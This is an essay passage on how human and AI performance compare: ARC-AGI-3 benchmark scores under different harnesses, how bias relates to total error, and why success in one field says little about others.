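People still do better than AI systems on some tests. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts the player in unfamiliar game-like environments without explaining the rules. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. In September it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages the model's memory. The foundation uses this harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms.

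On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent on a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working text. The underlying model was the same, so the 37-point difference came from the surrounding software, probably from better use of memory to keep track of what the model had already seen. Astra could therefore solve nearly everything without different parameters or a cure for its biases. None of the other results comes closer to isolating a cause.

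The higher score also makes it hard to say how far machines are behind people on this test. People take it with a memory that evolved for exploring unfamiliar places, so it seems fair to allow a machine some equivalent. But a harness can also contain ideas that engineers worked out for a particular kind of game. The standard harness limits such help, so 62.7 percent is the safer figure for comparing models, though it may understate what a complete system can do.

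### How a biased system can outperform people

Bias is only one source of error, so a machine can be more biased than a person but have less error from other sources. In this invented example, a person and a machine each estimate the same quantity many times, and bias combines with the other error as it did in the judge's estimates of risk.

| | Bias | Random variation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
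| Person | 2 | 10 | 10.2 |
| Machine | 4 | 3 | 5.0 |

The machine has twice the person's bias but about half the error. A psychologist who measured only bias would conclude that the person reasons better, even though the machine's estimates are more accurate.

A bias also does no harm when the task doesn't trigger it. A well-posed mathematics problem contains all the information the solver needs and usually nothing misleading. Xiao and Yu found that order had hardly any effect in conditions close to these. A model that does well on such problems might do much worse as a research assistant, because it would have to choose what to read and might start from its user's mistaken theory. High scores on tests with complete information may therefore exaggerate how well a model will do at work where information is incomplete.

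To measure how much of a machine's advantage comes from avoiding biases, researchers would need to change the model's biases while keeping its data, memory and computing power the same, and see how its performance on a useful task changed. None of the comparisons with people in Go, mathematics or persuasion did this. Xiao and Yu came closest by instructing models to look for contrary evidence or read both sides. Correcting the behaviour that looked biased did not reliably make the models' answers more accurate. In some cases the models opened more of the contrary evidence and became less accurate, and in others they became more accurate although they opened hardly any more.

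### Why one field does not measure the rest

In *Plenty of Room Above Us*, Muehlhauser pointed out that machines had already far surpassed humans at arithmetic, expected similar progress in chess and driving within twenty years, and saw no reason in principle why machines could not surpass us by as much at general reasoning. The lead in arithmetic shows that human ability is not a limit on what machines can do. But it is almost no evidence of how large a lead is possible elsewhere, because arithmetic has exact rules and complete information, and people are slow at it for reasons unrelated to judgment.

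Averaging the results of published contests between humans and machines also makes the two look closer in ability than they are across all tasks, because people arrange contests that either side could win. Nobody holds a contest in adding up spreadsheets, which a machine would obviously win, and for decades nobody held one in political negotiation, where humans were obviously better.

Chess programs took about fifty years to go from the level of the weakest human players to that of the best, and the program that beat the world champion could only play chess. Today, the same language model can attempt a proof, argue for a charity and explore an unfamiliar game, so success in one field is better evidence about the others than it used to be. Even so, in September 2026 Astra solved nearly every problem in a set of research mathematics but earned less than two thirds of the available score, on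 the standard harness, in games that people can solve without instructions.
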